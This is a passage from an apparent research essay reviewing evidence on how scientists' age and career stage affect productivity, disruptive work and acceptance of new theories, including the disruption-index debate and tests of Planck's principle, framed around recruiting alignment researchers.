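Not all of the other 80 per cent followed a clear alternative pattern. Two joined lines fitted clearly better than a single straight line for only a third of the professors, and many of the remaining records were probably too irregular to classify. The sample also excludes anyone who had retired or left academia before 2011. Even so, the result is a useful warning because it comes from the established subject closest to much alignment work. Professors were most often at their most productive in their fifth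 year, just before a typical tenure decision, but some peaked at every career stage.

### Studies that use real ages

Most of these studies measure time from a first paper, a doctorate or a first job, because publication databases rarely record birth dates. Kwiek and Roszka (2022), in *Academic vs. biological age in research on academic careers*, tested how well the date of a first paper predicts age, using a Polish register of 20,569 scientists and scholars. The correlation between career age and chronological age was 0.90 in immunology and microbiology and 0.89 in chemistry, but only 0.49 in psychology, 0.43 in economics and 0.35 in the arts and humanities. Career age therefore accounts for 81 per cent of the variation in age in immunology and microbiology, but 12 per cent in the arts and humanities (the squares of the correlations). One reason for the gap is that many Polish social scientists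 and humanists began to publish in international journals late in their careers. Career age is probably a poor guide to age in alignment too, since people come to the field from other occupations and often publish first on blogs.

*The effects of aging of scientists on their publication and citation patterns* (Gingras, Larivière and colleagues, 2008) used the actual ages of 6,388 Quebec academics who published at least one paper between 2000 and 2007. Output rose steeply from age 28 to 40 and more slowly until 50. After that, those still publishing continued at about three papers a year until retirement, while the average for all professors slowly declined because more of them had stopped publishing.

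Professors' average citations per paper fell from age 28 until age 50 to 55, then rose until 70. But among professors who were still publishing, the average number of papers in the most-cited 10 per cent kept rising until 70. Middle-aged professors were still writing influential papers, but they also published more minor ones, which lowered their average citations per paper. Among all professors, including those no longer publishing, the number of influential papers per professor levelled off after 40.

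In their review of earlier work, Kwiek and Roszka report that national studies elsewhere disagree about the peak. The table compares some of their examples with the Quebec figures and two other large studies. Rørstad (2015), in *Publication rate expressed by age, gender and academic position*, analysed Norwegian university researchers, and Abramo and colleagues studied nearly all Italian full professors in fields where citation measures are usable.

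| Country | People studied | Finding | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada (Quebec) | 6,388 academics | Output rises until about 50, then holds steady among those still publishing | Gingras and colleagues |
| Norway | A sample of scientists | Output peaks at 45–49, with large differences between fields | Kyvik, in Kwiek and Roszka |
| Norway | 11,500 scientists | Output peaks late in the career; people over 60 receive far fewer citations | Aksnes and others, in Kwiek and Roszka |
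| Norway | Almost 12,400 researchers | Academic position matters more than age | Rørstad |
| Italy | 11,989 full professors | Performance generally falls with age in every discipline | Abramo and colleagues |
| Spain | National Research Council scientists | Output holds steady or rises among top and middling performers, and tends to fall among the weakest | Costas and others, in Kwiek and Roszka |

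The Quebec and Italian results seem to conflict, but part of the difference may come from who was sampled. A 38-year-old in the Quebec data may be an ordinary junior professor, whereas a 38-year-old Italian full professor was promoted unusually early and is probably unusually good. Consistent with this explanation, Italian professors of a given age performed better if they had been full professors for longer. Comparing only full professors therefore makes younger researchers look better than they are relative to older ones, and including every rank has the opposite effect.

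Age also explains little of the difference in output between individuals. Rørstad found that age, gender and position together accounted for only 13.5 to 19 per cent of it.

### Generations, periods and people who leave

All the studies in the table except some of the older Norwegian work compare people of different ages at roughly the same time, so they also compare different generations. For example, Quebec universities hired many of their older professors in the 1960s and 1970s, when there was less competition for posts. Kyvik and Olsen compared Norwegian surveys from 1982, 1992 and 2001 and concluded that the apparent decline with age might be a difference between generations.

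Studies that follow the same people for decades have to allow for changes in the field. Way and colleagues found that computer scientists' yearly output rose by between 0.72 and 1.23 papers per person each decade. Someone who worked from 1980 to 2010 would therefore publish about two to four more papers a year at the end than at the start, even if age had no effect.

Better data cannot fully separate the three effects. A person's age a is always the current year y minus the year of birth b, so a − y + b = 0. Suppose that output depends on all three:

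output = αa + βy + γb.

Adding any number k to α and γ and subtracting it from β changes the result by k(a − y + b), which is zero. Any steady decline with age therefore fits the data exactly as well as some combination of steady trends over time and across generations. Researchers can still detect a sudden break or a bend in the curve, such as the change at tenure. But to estimate a steady trend, they have to assume something about the other two effects.

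Scientists who leave research also distort the averages for each age. Suppose half the scientists in a group average 40 citations a paper when young and 30 when old, while the other half average 20 and leave before middle age. If everyone publishes equally often, the group's average is 30 at the start and 30 at the end. Age appears to have no effect, even though the average for those who stayed fell from 40 to 30.

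Yu, Marschke and colleagues (2023), in *Publish or Perish*, measured this effect in 5.6 million biomedical papers from 1980 to 2009. They separated first authors, who usually do most of the work on a biomedical paper, from last authors, who usually run the laboratory. In a simple comparison between people, citations peaked when first authors had 6 to 10 years of experience and last authors had 11 to 15. When they compared each person only with the same person at other times, citations instead fell throughout the career. First authors at the very start of their careers received 19 more citations per paper than those with over 30 years of experience, and the youngest last authors received 14 more than the oldest. The average paper received about 29 citations.

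This seems to contradict the stable Q that Sinatra and colleagues found in physics. The fields and samples differ, but Clancy, who writes the research newsletter New Things Under the Sun, suggests a way to reconcile the findings. In the biomedical data, citations to a scientist's best paper in each period rise slightly over the first 20 years, even though the average falls. Scientists seem to keep producing good papers at about the same rate while adding more weak ones, much as in Quebec. Supervising more students may explain part of this but not all of it, because Yu and colleagues found the same decline in average citations after allowing for how many papers a person published. Both output and citations to the best papers drop sharply after about 25 years, or around age 50 for someone who first published at 25.

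### More able or more active

If young scientists were more able, and not just more active, each of their papers would have a better chance of success. Among physicists, that chance hardly changes over a career. Among biomedical scientists, the average paper gets worse from the start of a career, but the best papers don't get worse for at least 20 years. Among American academics on the tenure track, early papers do have a better chance, though the timing suggests that incentives are at least partly responsible. These results give little support to the idea that scientists lose their capacity for important work in their thirties or forties. The evidence of a decline after 50 is stronger, but it comes mainly from biomedicine.

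Younger researchers are not clearly more productive either. The biomedical scientists published most 21 to 25 years into their careers, and the Quebec professors in their fifties. Patents are an exception. Clancy describes a study of 1.5 million inventors in which patents per year peaked at around age 30.

These findings do not refute Jones's estimate that the potential for great achievements now peaks at nearly 40. He counted achievements per person, so both ability and activity affect his curve, and the achievements he counted were far rarer than a scientist's most-cited paper. Only 5 per cent of the physicists in the main sample wrote a paper that received 200 citations in ten years. A rule that holds for ordinary careers could fail for the few ideas that reorganise a field, and *Quantifying the dynamics of peak innovation in scientific careers* (2023) found that the timing of a scientist's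 paper that most displaces earlier work is not entirely random.

The studies also mostly follow people within established disciplines, so they cannot show how well a physicist would do after moving to alignment at 45. They can still help a funder compare applicants. In the biomedical data, last authors in the first five years of their careers get about 14 more citations per paper than the same people do 30 years later. But many young researchers leave, and those who remain at the end are better than the average beginner by about 11 citations per paper. The two effects nearly cancel, so a simple comparison of young and old last authors shows a gap of only 1.5 citations. A funder who could tell which beginners would last should prefer them to older applicants, but choosing by age alone would gain almost nothing.

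## Citation studies of new ideas and disruptive work

Most career studies measure how often other researchers cite a paper, which is a poor guide to whether it contains a new idea. A useful table of measurements can be cited hundreds of times, while a strange new theory may be cited almost never for years. Some researchers have tried to detect new ideas from the words in a paper, or from the earlier works that later papers cite alongside it. Their results favour young scientists more clearly than studies of citation counts do. But many of these results depend on a single index, and critics doubt that it measures new ideas at all.

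### New words in biomedicine

A new idea in biomedicine usually brings new terms with it, so the year a term first appears in the literature roughly dates the idea. If a term first appeared in 1985, for example, a paper that used it in 1987 was working with a new idea. In *Age and the Trying Out of New Ideas*, Packalen and Bhattacharya (2019) applied this method to the text of nearly all biomedical articles since 1946 and found that papers by younger researchers were more likely to build on new ideas.

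Comparing papers in this way avoids the base-rate problem. Fame doesn't distort the result either, because the measure uses what the authors wrote, not how others received it. But it measures how early scientists use a new idea, not whether they came up with it. A laboratory among the first hundred to try a technique would score well, while a scientist who overturned an old theory using that theory's existing terms would not.

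Packalen and Bhattacharya also found that papers with a young first author and a more experienced last author, usually the head of the laboratory, were more likely to try out newer ideas than papers with any other pairing. Perhaps the young author brings the idea and the older one can tell that it is worth pursuing, or the older one hears of it first and gives it to a student who has not yet committed to anything else. Under either explanation, two beginners working together would lack an experienced colleague to recognize or supply promising new ideas.

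Packalen and Bhattacharya conclude that their results strengthen the case for funding young researchers. The results strengthen the case for funding experienced supervisors about as much. Born and Jordan, for example, were an experienced supervisor of 42 and a young researcher of 22 when they worked out matrix mechanics.

### How the disruption index works

Most of the newer studies use the disruption index, which Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith devised to measure changes in technology. The idea behind it is that when a paper replaces earlier work, later authors stop citing that earlier work. To score a paper, a researcher collects the later papers that cite it or cite anything in its reference list, often over five or ten years, and counts three numbers:

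- nᵢ, the later papers that cite it but none of its references
- nⱼ, the later papers that cite both it and at least one of its references
- nₖ, the later papers that cite at least one of its references but not the paper itself

The index is then

D = (nᵢ − nⱼ)/(nᵢ + nⱼ + nₖ).

It runs from −1 to 1, and a paper with a positive score counts as disruptive. Suppose 12 later papers cite an article alone, 4 cite it along with one of its references, and 24 cite only the references. Then

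D = (12 − 4)/(12 + 4 + 24) = 0.20.

This is a high score. In *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (Park, Leahey and Funk, 2025), an average paper scores 0.040 and a Nobel-winning one 0.131. If the article had drawn on famous works, and 784 later papers had cited its references but not the article itself, it would score 8/800, or 0.01, with the same 16 citations.

An important paper can also score badly because it had an important predecessor. Fang and Evans (2025), in *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science*, give an example from AI. The paper that introduced the attention mechanism supplied the central idea of the transformer, the design behind modern language models. The transformer paper cites the attention paper, but it also cites an older type of network that the attention paper built on, so the citation lowers the attention paper's score. Born and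 Jordan's paper would likewise lose points whenever a physicist cited it together with Heisenberg's.

### Disruption and old references over a career

In May 2026, Haochuan Cui, Yiling Lin, Lingfei Wu and James Evans used the index in *Aging and the narrowing of scientific innovation*, a policy article in *Science*. According to *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age*, a University of Chicago summary (Steimer, 2026), they studied 12.5 million scholars who published between 1960 and 2020 and had at least three publications. They measured age from a scholar's first publication. As scholars' careers went on, their papers became less disruptive but more novel, meaning they drew on earlier work from areas that nobody had connected before.

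Wu told Pittwire, the University of Pittsburgh's news service, that older people recombine ideas more because they know more. If that is right, the long training that delays a scientist's first contribution later helps them combine existing ideas in original ways.

The works that scientists cited also grew older, by about one month for each year of a career, or a little over three years after 40 years. *Aging Scientists and Slowed Advance* (Cui, Wu and Evans, 2022), a preprint on an earlier sample, had found a slightly larger change. In that sample, the average age of cited work rose from eight years to twelve over a 40-year career. According to Pittwire, the work a scientist cited most often typically came out two years before the scientist's own first paper.

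Scientists may cite old work for reasons other than attachment. Running a laboratory and reviewing papers leave less time for reading. Wu and his colleagues also compared preprints with the published versions and concluded that older reviewers push authors towards older references, so a paper's reference list partly reflects its reviewers' preferences. In some fields, old references are not a sign of stale thinking. Mathematicians in the preprint cited works about 13 years old on average, compared with about seven years for computer scientists, because methods of proof stay useful longer than software does.

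Evans goes further and says that older scientists fight new ideas, but the preprint offers only weak evidence for this. It used a neural network to classify 236 million citations by purpose, and found that the share of papers with at least one critical citation rose by about 15 per cent over thirty years of a career. But it counted every citation that contrasted or compared two works as critical, and a scientist who compares her results with a younger colleague's is not necessarily attacking that colleague.

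The most direct evidence on disruption comes from the Science article's study of 64,385 scientists whose careers lasted at least 40 years. Their chance of producing a paper in the most disruptive 10 per cent fell sharply with career age in every field, a finding quoted by Larrègue and Gingras (2026) in their critique of the article, *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*. Near the start of a career, that chance was about 25 per cent.

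Everyone in this group stayed in research for decades, so people dropping out can't explain the fall. A decline across all of science could still partly explain it. Park and colleagues report that average disruption fell by 15.5 percentile points between 1945 and 2010. If that decline was steady, a scientist's work would drop nearly 10 points over a 40-year career even if aging had no effect.

Ranking each paper only against others from the same year and field removes this problem. Fang and Evans ranked papers this way. Disruption scores still fell as academic age rose when every paper had at least ten years to collect citations, so publication year doesn't explain the whole pattern.

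### What the index picks up

Larrègue and Gingras object that a change in citation patterns is not a change in ideas. They point out that three citations are enough to make a paper disruptive. If two later papers cite it alone, a third also cites one of its references, and nobody else cites those references, then

D = (2 − 1)/3 = 0.33,

which is two and a half times the score that Park and colleagues give for a Nobel-winning paper.

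Cui and his coauthors also wrote that countries with younger scientific workforces, such as China and India, tend to produce more disruptive work. Larrègue and Gingras replotted the 2010 data and added the missing labels. The most disruptive countries were Iraq, where 57.5 per cent of papers had a positive disruption score, and Nigeria, with 56 per cent. India came 26th with 34.3 per cent and China 66th with 26.9 per cent. Researchers in Iraq, Nigeria and China had almost the same average career age, between 5.2 and 5.5 years, so youth cannot explain why Iraq's share was more than twice China's.

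Larrègue and Gingras suspect that the index reflects the habits of small and poorly funded research systems, whose authors may replace internationally known references with local ones. The ten highest-scoring countries had an average of 2,608 authors, compared with 40,348 for the ten lowest. Across all countries, though, the correlation between the number of authors and the share of disruptive papers was −0.20, so size explains little of the variation.

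This seriously weakens the comparison of countries but weakens the evidence on careers less, because a physicist's citing habits at 30 and at 60 probably differ less than those of Iraqi and Chinese researchers. The three-citation example mainly shows that individual scores are noisy, and random noise would obscure a relation with age rather than create one. Something that changes over a career must therefore be lowering the scores, but it is unclear whether that is originality.

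One alternative explanation is the length of reference lists. *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024) is one of several critiques that attribute the fall in disruption over the decades to longer lists. Suppose that each later paper citing an article has a 2 per cent chance of also citing any given reference in it. If the article has 20 references, about 67 per cent of the later papers will cite none of them. If it has 60, about 30 per cent will. Without the nₖ term, the article's score falls from 0.34 to −0.40, even though its content hasn't changed. If senior scientists write longer reference lists, their papers will look less disruptive for this reason alone.

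Citing older work may have a similar effect, because old works that people still cite are often famous, and famous references raise nₖ. Cui and his coauthors' two main findings, that older scientists cite older work and that their work is less disruptive, may therefore be partly the same finding.

In the extreme case, a paper with no recorded references gets a perfect score of 1 from a single citation, because nⱼ and nₖ are both zero. Critics at Vrije Universiteit Brussel and elsewhere argued in Nature on 12 August 2026 that such database entries account for part of the apparent decline in disruption since 1945. INSEAD, the business school where Michael Park works, reports that Park, Leahey and Funk replied the same day with a reanalysis using the critics' dataset and statistical model, and still found a large decline. In their earlier response, they had shown that the critics' data included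 456 *For Dummies* guides and 24 Curious George picture books.

That dispute is about decades rather than ages, but it shows how badly the index would work for alignment. Much of the field's writing appears in blog posts, and a post without a list of references would get the maximum disruption score as soon as anyone cited it. The blog post *Is science really running out of disruption?* (2026) describes a more basic problem, that a field needs a paradigm before anyone can disrupt it. Without a consensus among researchers, apparent disruption may be a fashion or an outside influence.

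### Foundations and tools

Cui and his coauthors do not seem to have answered Larrègue and Gingras directly, but Evans and Hongbo Fang accept much of the case against the index in their own paper. They found that in 74 per cent of the citations that count as disruptive, the later paper cites neither the references of the work it cites nor any other paper that builds on that work. They call these citations generalizing. Researchers tend to cite software, standard methods and review articles this way, because they want to use them and don't need to discuss their history.

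Fang and Evans distinguish these from foundational citations, in which the later paper cites a work mainly alongside others that built on it. A paper's foundation score is the share of its citations that are foundational. This score identified papers that won major prizes or introduced new concepts better than the disruption index did. An earlier study by Wu, Evans and a colleague had reported that Nobel-winning papers ranked around the 98th percentile for disruption, but in Fang and Evans's analysis they averaged the 55th.

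Fang and Evans report that academic age has a strong negative association with generalizing work but a weak positive one with foundational work. Across countries, they found no significant correlation between authors' average academic age and their foundation scores. Much of what looked like a youthful talent for overturning ideas may therefore be a tendency to produce things that other people can use without knowing the background. For example, a young alignment researcher who writes widely used testing software has done valuable work without giving the field a paradigm.

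Fang and Evans also report an exception that favors younger researchers. When papers had at least ten years of citations and the foundation score also counted nₖ in its denominator, foundational work fell with academic age too, though less than disruption did. Whether foundational work rises or falls with age therefore depends on how many years of citations are counted and which version of the score is used, and nobody has shown which version comes closest to what historians would call a new foundation.

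### The end of mandatory retirement

Cui and his coauthors also tested whether older scientists make a field rely on old work. Until 1994, American universities could require professors to retire at 70. If older scientists have this effect, letting them stay past 70 should have made the works cited in American papers older relative to those cited in British papers. The researchers report in their supplementary material that the change caused a sustained shift of this kind.

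The effect was small. Larrègue and Gingras note that the American and British figures differed significantly only in 1998 and 1999, by about 0.3 years.

Yet later retirement by professors could not easily explain even 0.3 years. At one month of reference age per career year, the average career age of American authors would have to rise by 3.6 years. Suppose that professors who stayed on past 70 made up 3 per cent of authors and had careers 30 years longer than average. They would raise the average career age by 0.9 years and the average age of references by less than a month, a quarter of the reported effect. The rest would have to come from their influence on younger colleagues, which the study's authors believe in, or from another difference between the two countries.

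Larrègue and Gingras extended the comparison to earlier and later years. In the original study's database, references were getting older in both countries long before 1994, and the small gap between the countries began to open around 1989. In Web of Science, another large database, there was almost no gap between 1995 and 2024, when American references averaged 10 years old and British ones 9.9. Larrègue and Gingras also stress that the two countries' series have a correlation of 0.97, but this is a weak argument, because two rising series can correlate closely while a small gap opens between them. The gap's early start and its near absence from Web of Science are much stronger evidence against the claim that the retirement rule caused a lasting shift.

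The comparison measures only the age of references, so it would have been weak evidence about disruption even if it had worked. Larrègue and Gingras add that France, Germany and Switzerland still make professors retire, and that none of them scores higher than the United States on disruption. The sudden deaths of star scientists provide a more precise test, because each death removes one person from one subfield on a known date.

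### Scientists who keep changing fields

If newness to a field matters more than youth, scientists who keep moving should stay original for longer. Lin, Risha and colleagues (2026), in *The Longevity of Innovation*, tested this on 49 million publications by 3 million scientists. They measured how quickly a scientist enters new fields with the relation

F ∝ N^β,

where N is the number of papers published so far and F is the number of fields they cover. Herbert Simon, who worked on psychology, economics and computer science, has a β of 0.72, so doubling his papers meant covering about 65 per cent more fields. Giovanni Abbiendi, a specialist physicist, has a β of 0.23, and doubling his papers meant covering only 17 per cent more.

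Among 87,419 scientists with careers of at least 40 years, Lin and colleagues then compared the quarter with the highest β, the generalists, with the quarter with the lowest, the specialists. The chance that a paper was among the most disruptive 5 per cent fell with career age in both groups, but it was higher for generalists at every stage. Generalists late in their careers were about as disruptive as specialists at the start of theirs.

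This is encouraging for anyone thinking of moving into alignment at 45, but it does not independently support the Science article, because Lin and Wu worked on both studies and both studies rely on the disruption index.

Some of the index's problems may be worse here. Generalists publish alone more often than specialists do, and Fang and Evans found that teams of one or two are especially good at the generalizing work that the index favours.

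Newcomers may also get high disruption scores because they don't know the literature. Suppose an economist moves into psychology and writes a paper that omits the field's standard works. When later psychologists cite the paper alongside those works, their citations count as disruptive because the works aren't in the economist's reference list. An insider who made the same point and cited the standard works would get a lower score. Lin and colleagues found that teams made up entirely of generalists were more disruptive even among papers that cited the same number of fields, but that comparison doesn't control for which works the teams left out.

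Generalists also published fewer papers a year. The study gives the chance that each paper is disruptive, so specialists may have produced as many disruptive papers in total by writing more. Generalists became rarer over the twentieth century in all ten disciplines that Lin and colleagues examined, which is worrying if they are right that disruption comes from renewal. Students also tended to be generalists or specialists like their supervisors.

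### Age or newness to a field

None of the studies using the disruption index measures chronological age, so they cannot show that being 25 helps. However, comparing generalists with specialists roughly separates the effect of career age from that of time in a field. Generalists, who kept entering new fields, still declined, but substantially more slowly than specialists, which suggests that both career age and time in a field matter.

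The third possibility is that generalists differed from specialists from the start. They scored higher even at the beginning of their careers, when both groups were equally new to research, so at least part of their later advantage can't come from having changed fields. Lin and colleagues also calculate β from a scientist's whole career, so being classed as a specialist partly reflects a lack of interest in moving. Someone without that interest might not gain much from being pushed into a new field at 50.

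Cui, Wu and Evans found in their 2022 preprint that scientists who took up new topics, moved to new institutions or worked with younger coauthors cited more recent work than those who did not. The preprint has the same weakness, since changing topic may lead scientists to read newer work, or scientists who read widely may be more likely to change topic.

A change in how libraries shelved journals comes closer to an experiment. In the 1980s, scientists still found papers by walking to the shelves, where journals stood in alphabetical order. Under the old rules, libraries filed a journal under an organisation's name if its title included one, so the *Journal of the American Medical Association* stood among the titles beginning with A. New rules moved it to J, next to journals its readers previously had no reason to pass. Libraries adopted the new rules in different years between 1979 and 1989.

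Nahm, Murciano-Goroff and colleagues (2023), in *Serendipity in Science*, used the journals' move to study 523,511 scientists at 115 universities in the United States and Canada. After the move, scientists they classed as more open cited newer and less familiar work, and their papers became more innovative than those of less open colleagues. Scientists with deep experience in a subject relied more on older, familiar references, perhaps because they already had copies of the papers they needed. But their papers were no more or less innovative than those of scientists with less experience.

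Deep experience changed what people cited without making their work less original, which is a reason to be cautious about studies that treat old references as a sign of decline. The result suggests that openness matters more than inexperience. However, only the shelving changed for outside reasons, and the open scientists may have differed from the others in ways the study did not measure.

In Lin and colleagues' data, teams of generalists were more disruptive than mixed teams, while Packalen and Bhattacharya found that the best pairing for new ideas was a young researcher with an experienced one. These findings are compatible because team members can have similar breadth but very different amounts of experience. Neither study isolates newly formed teams or teams made up mostly of beginners, which would most closely match many alignment projects. Even a high score for beginners would not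 show that youth was the cause, since beginners are usually young, early in their careers and new to the field all at once.

A better test would follow the same scientists before and after they changed fields, and compare them with young people who entered those fields in the same year. It should also use a measure like Packalen and Bhattacharya's, which doesn't depend on whether a newcomer knows what to cite. Until someone does this, the best guess about a 45-year-old physicist who has just moved into alignment comes from the evidence on generalists. It suggests that if she changes fields readily, she is about as likely to write something disruptive as a young specialist, and less likely than a young researcher who also changes fields readily.

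## Who accepts a new theory: tests of Planck's principle

Few scientists invent an important theory, but most have to decide at some point whether to accept one. Max Planck thought that opponents of a new theory rarely came to accept it. He wrote in his autobiography that a new truth wins because its opponents die and younger scientists grow up with it, not because the opponents "see the light".

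Planck was complaining about the reception of his work on the second law of thermodynamics, not quantum theory. The second law implies that some processes, such as the flow of heat from a hot body to a cold one, never reverse by themselves. Planck wrote his doctoral thesis on it in 1879, the year he turned 21, and later said that the thesis had no effect on other physicists. *Water ascent in trees and lianas*, a botanical paper that discusses his remark, quotes his complaint that Hermann von Helmholtz had apparently not read the thesis and that Gustav Kirchhoff rejected it. Both men were in their fifties, but so was Rudolf Clausius, whose ideas the thesis developed, and Helmholtz soon recognised the importance of those ideas.

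Planck also quarrelled with the energeticists, a school led by the chemist Wilhelm Ostwald that wanted to base physics on energy alone. Peter Messeri pointed out in 1988 that this dispute was hardly generational. Ostwald was only five years older than Planck, while Ludwig Boltzmann, whose work helped win physicists over to Planck's view, was 14 years older. By Planck's own rough dates, his thesis went from neglect to universal acceptance in little more than ten years, too short for one generation to replace another.

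Planck didn't fit his own principle very well either. Fischer notes in *Max Planck on innovation and age* that Planck was an early supporter of Einstein. Planck took up relativity in his late forties, but he remained sceptical of Einstein's light quanta for years.

Planck's principle claims that older scientists are slower to accept new theories, and that fields change mainly because new members replace old ones. Even if older scientists take a few years longer to accept a theory, most of a field can accept it long before they die.

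### Evolution and oxygen

Charles Darwin expected much the same as Planck. He wrote that he did not expect to convince experienced naturalists and looked instead to "young and rising naturalists". Kuhn quoted the passage, and Clerestory's *Walking the Planck* (2020) discusses it.

David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond tested this in *Planck's Principle* (1978). They compared how old British scientists were in 1859, when Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, with when each accepted evolution. Most had accepted it by 1869, and the rest were, on average, almost ten years older than those who had. Among those who had accepted it, however, age in 1859 was unrelated to how quickly they did so.

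A gap of ten years sounds large, but age can still be a poor guide to what any one scientist will do. If a share h of scientists hold out, the holdouts are d years older on average, and ages within each group have a standard deviation of s, then age accounts for this share of the variation in acceptance:

h(1 − h)d² / (h(1 − h)d² + s²).

Suppose that a fifth of scientists held out, that they were on average ten years older than the converts, and that ages within each group had a standard deviation of 12 years. Age would then account for 16/160, or 10 per cent, of the variation in acceptance. If ages in each group follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen holdout would be older than a randomly chosen convert about 72 per cent of the time. Apart from the ten-year gap, the starting figures are invented, but they show how some accounts of the Darwinian case can stress the age difference while others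 can call age a minor factor.

Fischer cites *Planck's Principle Revisited* (1995), by Sharon Levin, Paula Stephan and Mary Walker, for a study of 78 scientists' written opinions between 1859 and 1869, which found that age had no influence on whether they accepted evolution. That is hard to reconcile with a ten-year age gap between converts and holdouts, and a one-sentence summary isn't enough to resolve the conflict. The treatment of holdouts can easily change such a result. If eight scientists convert at times unrelated to their age and the two oldest never convert, a study of only the converts will find no effect of age. But counting everyone who died unconverted as a holdout would exaggerate the effect, because a naturalist who was 75 in 1859 and died in 1862 had only three years to change his mind.

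Charles Lyell, who began his *Principles of Geology* at 29, was 62 when Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* came out. He hesitated for most of the next decade before endorsing evolution in a new edition of the *Principles*. Darwin recalled in his autobiography that he had once told Lyell scientists should die at 60, because after that they would oppose every new doctrine. After accepting evolution, Lyell joked that he hoped he would now be allowed to live.

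In the chemical revolution, the effect of age changed over time. H. Gilman McCann, in *Chemistry Transformed* (1978), examined scientific papers from 1760 to 1795 and recorded whether they used Lavoisier's theory, in which burning substances combine with oxygen, instead of the older phlogiston theory. Over the whole period, younger authors were more likely to use the oxygen theory. But the earliest converts, between 1772 and 1777, were middle-aged men with close ties to Lavoisier. The young took the lead only after 1785, when most conversions happened.

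Some of those young authors may never have converted, because a chemist who began training in 1787 could learn the oxygen theory from the start. That fits Planck's remark about a generation growing up with an idea, but it doesn't show how readily young people change their minds. The early converts did have to change their minds, and they also had unusual access to Lavoisier and his experiments.

McCann also compared France and Britain. The average age of French scientists fell during this period while that of British scientists rose, and he argued that the ageing of the British community slowed acceptance among its members of every age. This would matter more than a difference between individuals, because it implies that older scientists hold back their younger colleagues. However, he compared only two countries, and the influence of individual chemists could also explain the difference.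 Lavoisier lived in France, and Joseph Priestley, who defended phlogiston all his life, did most of his work in Britain. The historian Hasok Chang also told Chemistry World that many respected chemists never joined Lavoisier, so the usual story of a swift and complete conversion is doubtful.

### Economic history and moving continents

Diamond published another test in *Age and the Acceptance of Cliometrics* (1980). Cliometrics is the use of economic theory and statistics to study history. He classified 117 people, apparently from the Economic History Association's 1977 directory, as cliometricians or not. Year of birth predicted the classification but explained less than 10 per cent of the variation.

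A larger effect would not have surprised economists, since people near retirement have little time left to benefit from new skills. A 60-year-old historian might admire cliometrics and still sensibly decline to learn it. Diamond's measure would not distinguish this historian from one who thought the method worthless, so even the small effect he found may partly reflect the effort of retraining.

He had also tried to study the acceptance of marginal utility theory, which explains prices by the value people put on one more unit of a good, but he abandoned the attempt because he doubted its value. The sample was small and the dates of acceptance were hard to establish. Everyone on his list of accepters had also been between 4 and 34 years old when the theory appeared in 1871, so the list cannot show whether older economists resisted it.

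The strongest evidence against Planck comes from geology. In the 1920s, most geologists rejected Alfred Wegener's theory that the continents drift. Evidence from the magnetism of rocks revived interest in it in the 1950s, but most earth scientists still thought large sideways movements of the crust were impossible well into the 1960s. In 1966 and 1967, discoveries about the sea floor, magnetism and earthquakes convinced many of them. By the early 1970s, the great majority had accepted plate tectonics, the theory that the crust consists of large plates that move slowly over the mantle.

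Messeri read the publications of 96 North American earth scientists who worked on relevant questions during this period, and dated when each began research that assumed the crust moves. He also collected information about their training, interests and careers to account for differences in specialism and eminence. He measured age by career age.

Scientists who had adopted the new view by 1963 were on average 19 years older than those who had not. Those who adopted it in 1964 were 23 years older than the remaining sceptics. From 1966, as opinion shifted towards the theory, the gap narrowed and then reversed, and the later converts were disproportionately young.

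There were few early adopters, so a handful of unusual careers could have produced much of the gap. But the gap is in the opposite direction from what Planck's principle predicts, and it matches the sequence McCann found among French chemists.

Defenders of Planck could say that geology took 40 years to accept that continents move, and that by then most of Wegener's opponents had retired or died. The physicist James Trefil argues more simply that geologists lacked the evidence. Parts of Wegener's theory were wrong, and he had no mechanism that could move a continent. Once the data arrived in the 1960s, geologists switched in less than five years. The early adopters also had longer careers behind them than their colleagues. If long exposure to a profession that regarded moving continents as nonsense had closed geologists' minds, these early adopters should have been the last to convert.

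### Why senior scientists can move first

Messeri's explanation depends on how risky it is to support a theory. A scientist who adopts a theory that most colleagues think absurd may lose grants, jobs and reputation, and senior scientists can better withstand those losses. Once the theory becomes respectable, that risk disappears. Younger scientists then have more reason to adopt it quickly, because they will spend more of their careers using it.

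A simple calculation shows how this could reverse the order of conversion without anyone becoming more or less open-minded. Suppose that a scientist gains B by supporting a theory that turns out to be right and loses C by supporting one that turns out to be wrong. If she thinks the probability that it is right is p, supporting it is worthwhile when pB > (1 − p)C, or

p > C/(B + C).

Suppose a professor with a permanent post has B = 1 and C = 1. She should support the theory once she thinks it more likely right than wrong. A junior colleague has more years in which to benefit, so suppose his B is 2. While the theory is disreputable, a mistake could end his career, so suppose his C is 6. He should wait until he is 75 per cent sure. If the theory becomes respectable and his C falls to 1, he needs to be only 33 per cent sure, while she still needs to be 50 per cent sure. The numbers are invented,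 but the order in which the two would accept the theory reverses, as it did among the geologists.

This also means that publications can misrepresent what people believe. A young geologist who accepted moving continents in 1963 but kept quiet about it would appear in Messeri's data as a sceptic. But public support matters more to a new theory than private belief, because other people can't build on work that nobody publishes.

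Access to evidence can also affect when a scientist accepts a theory. Lavoisier's associates could judge his work earlier than a chemist who knew it only from reports. Such access may come with seniority, because established scientists know more people and hear about results sooner, but a student in the laboratory that produces the results has it too.

The evidence that disruptive papers become rarer over a career does not conflict with the evidence from geology, because inventing a theory is a different task from judging one that already exists. Experience can make inventing harder by bringing familiar solutions to mind too quickly. It can still help a senior scientist judge a theory, because an experienced researcher knows which facts the theory has to explain.

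Every theory in these studies succeeded, which makes people who accept new ideas easily look good. Suppose one in ten bold theories is right. A scientist who accepts all ten will look open-minded in a study of the successful one, even though she was wrong about the other nine. A geologist who rejected Wegener's theory in 1925 and accepted plate tectonics in 1967 may have judged the evidence well both times. To find out whether age improves or damages judgment, researchers would also have to record who accepted the theories that failed.

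### Newcomers matter more than funerals

Geology changed in five years, which is too short for older scientists dying or retiring to be the only explanation. If careers last 35 years and a field is not growing, only about 14 per cent of its members joined in the last five years, so most of the field still has to be persuaded. If the field grows by 25 per cent a year, more than two-thirds joined in that time, so newcomers can give a new idea a clear majority even if nobody who was there at the start changes their mind or leaves.

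Sobchuk and Beheim (2025), in *Does literature evolve one funeral at a time?*, separate these causes with an equation from evolutionary biology. Applied to a scientific field, let φ be the share of members who accept a theory at the start of a period, and let Δφ be the change in that share by the end. Then

RΔφ = i(φᵢ − φ) − e(φₑ − φ) + rδ.

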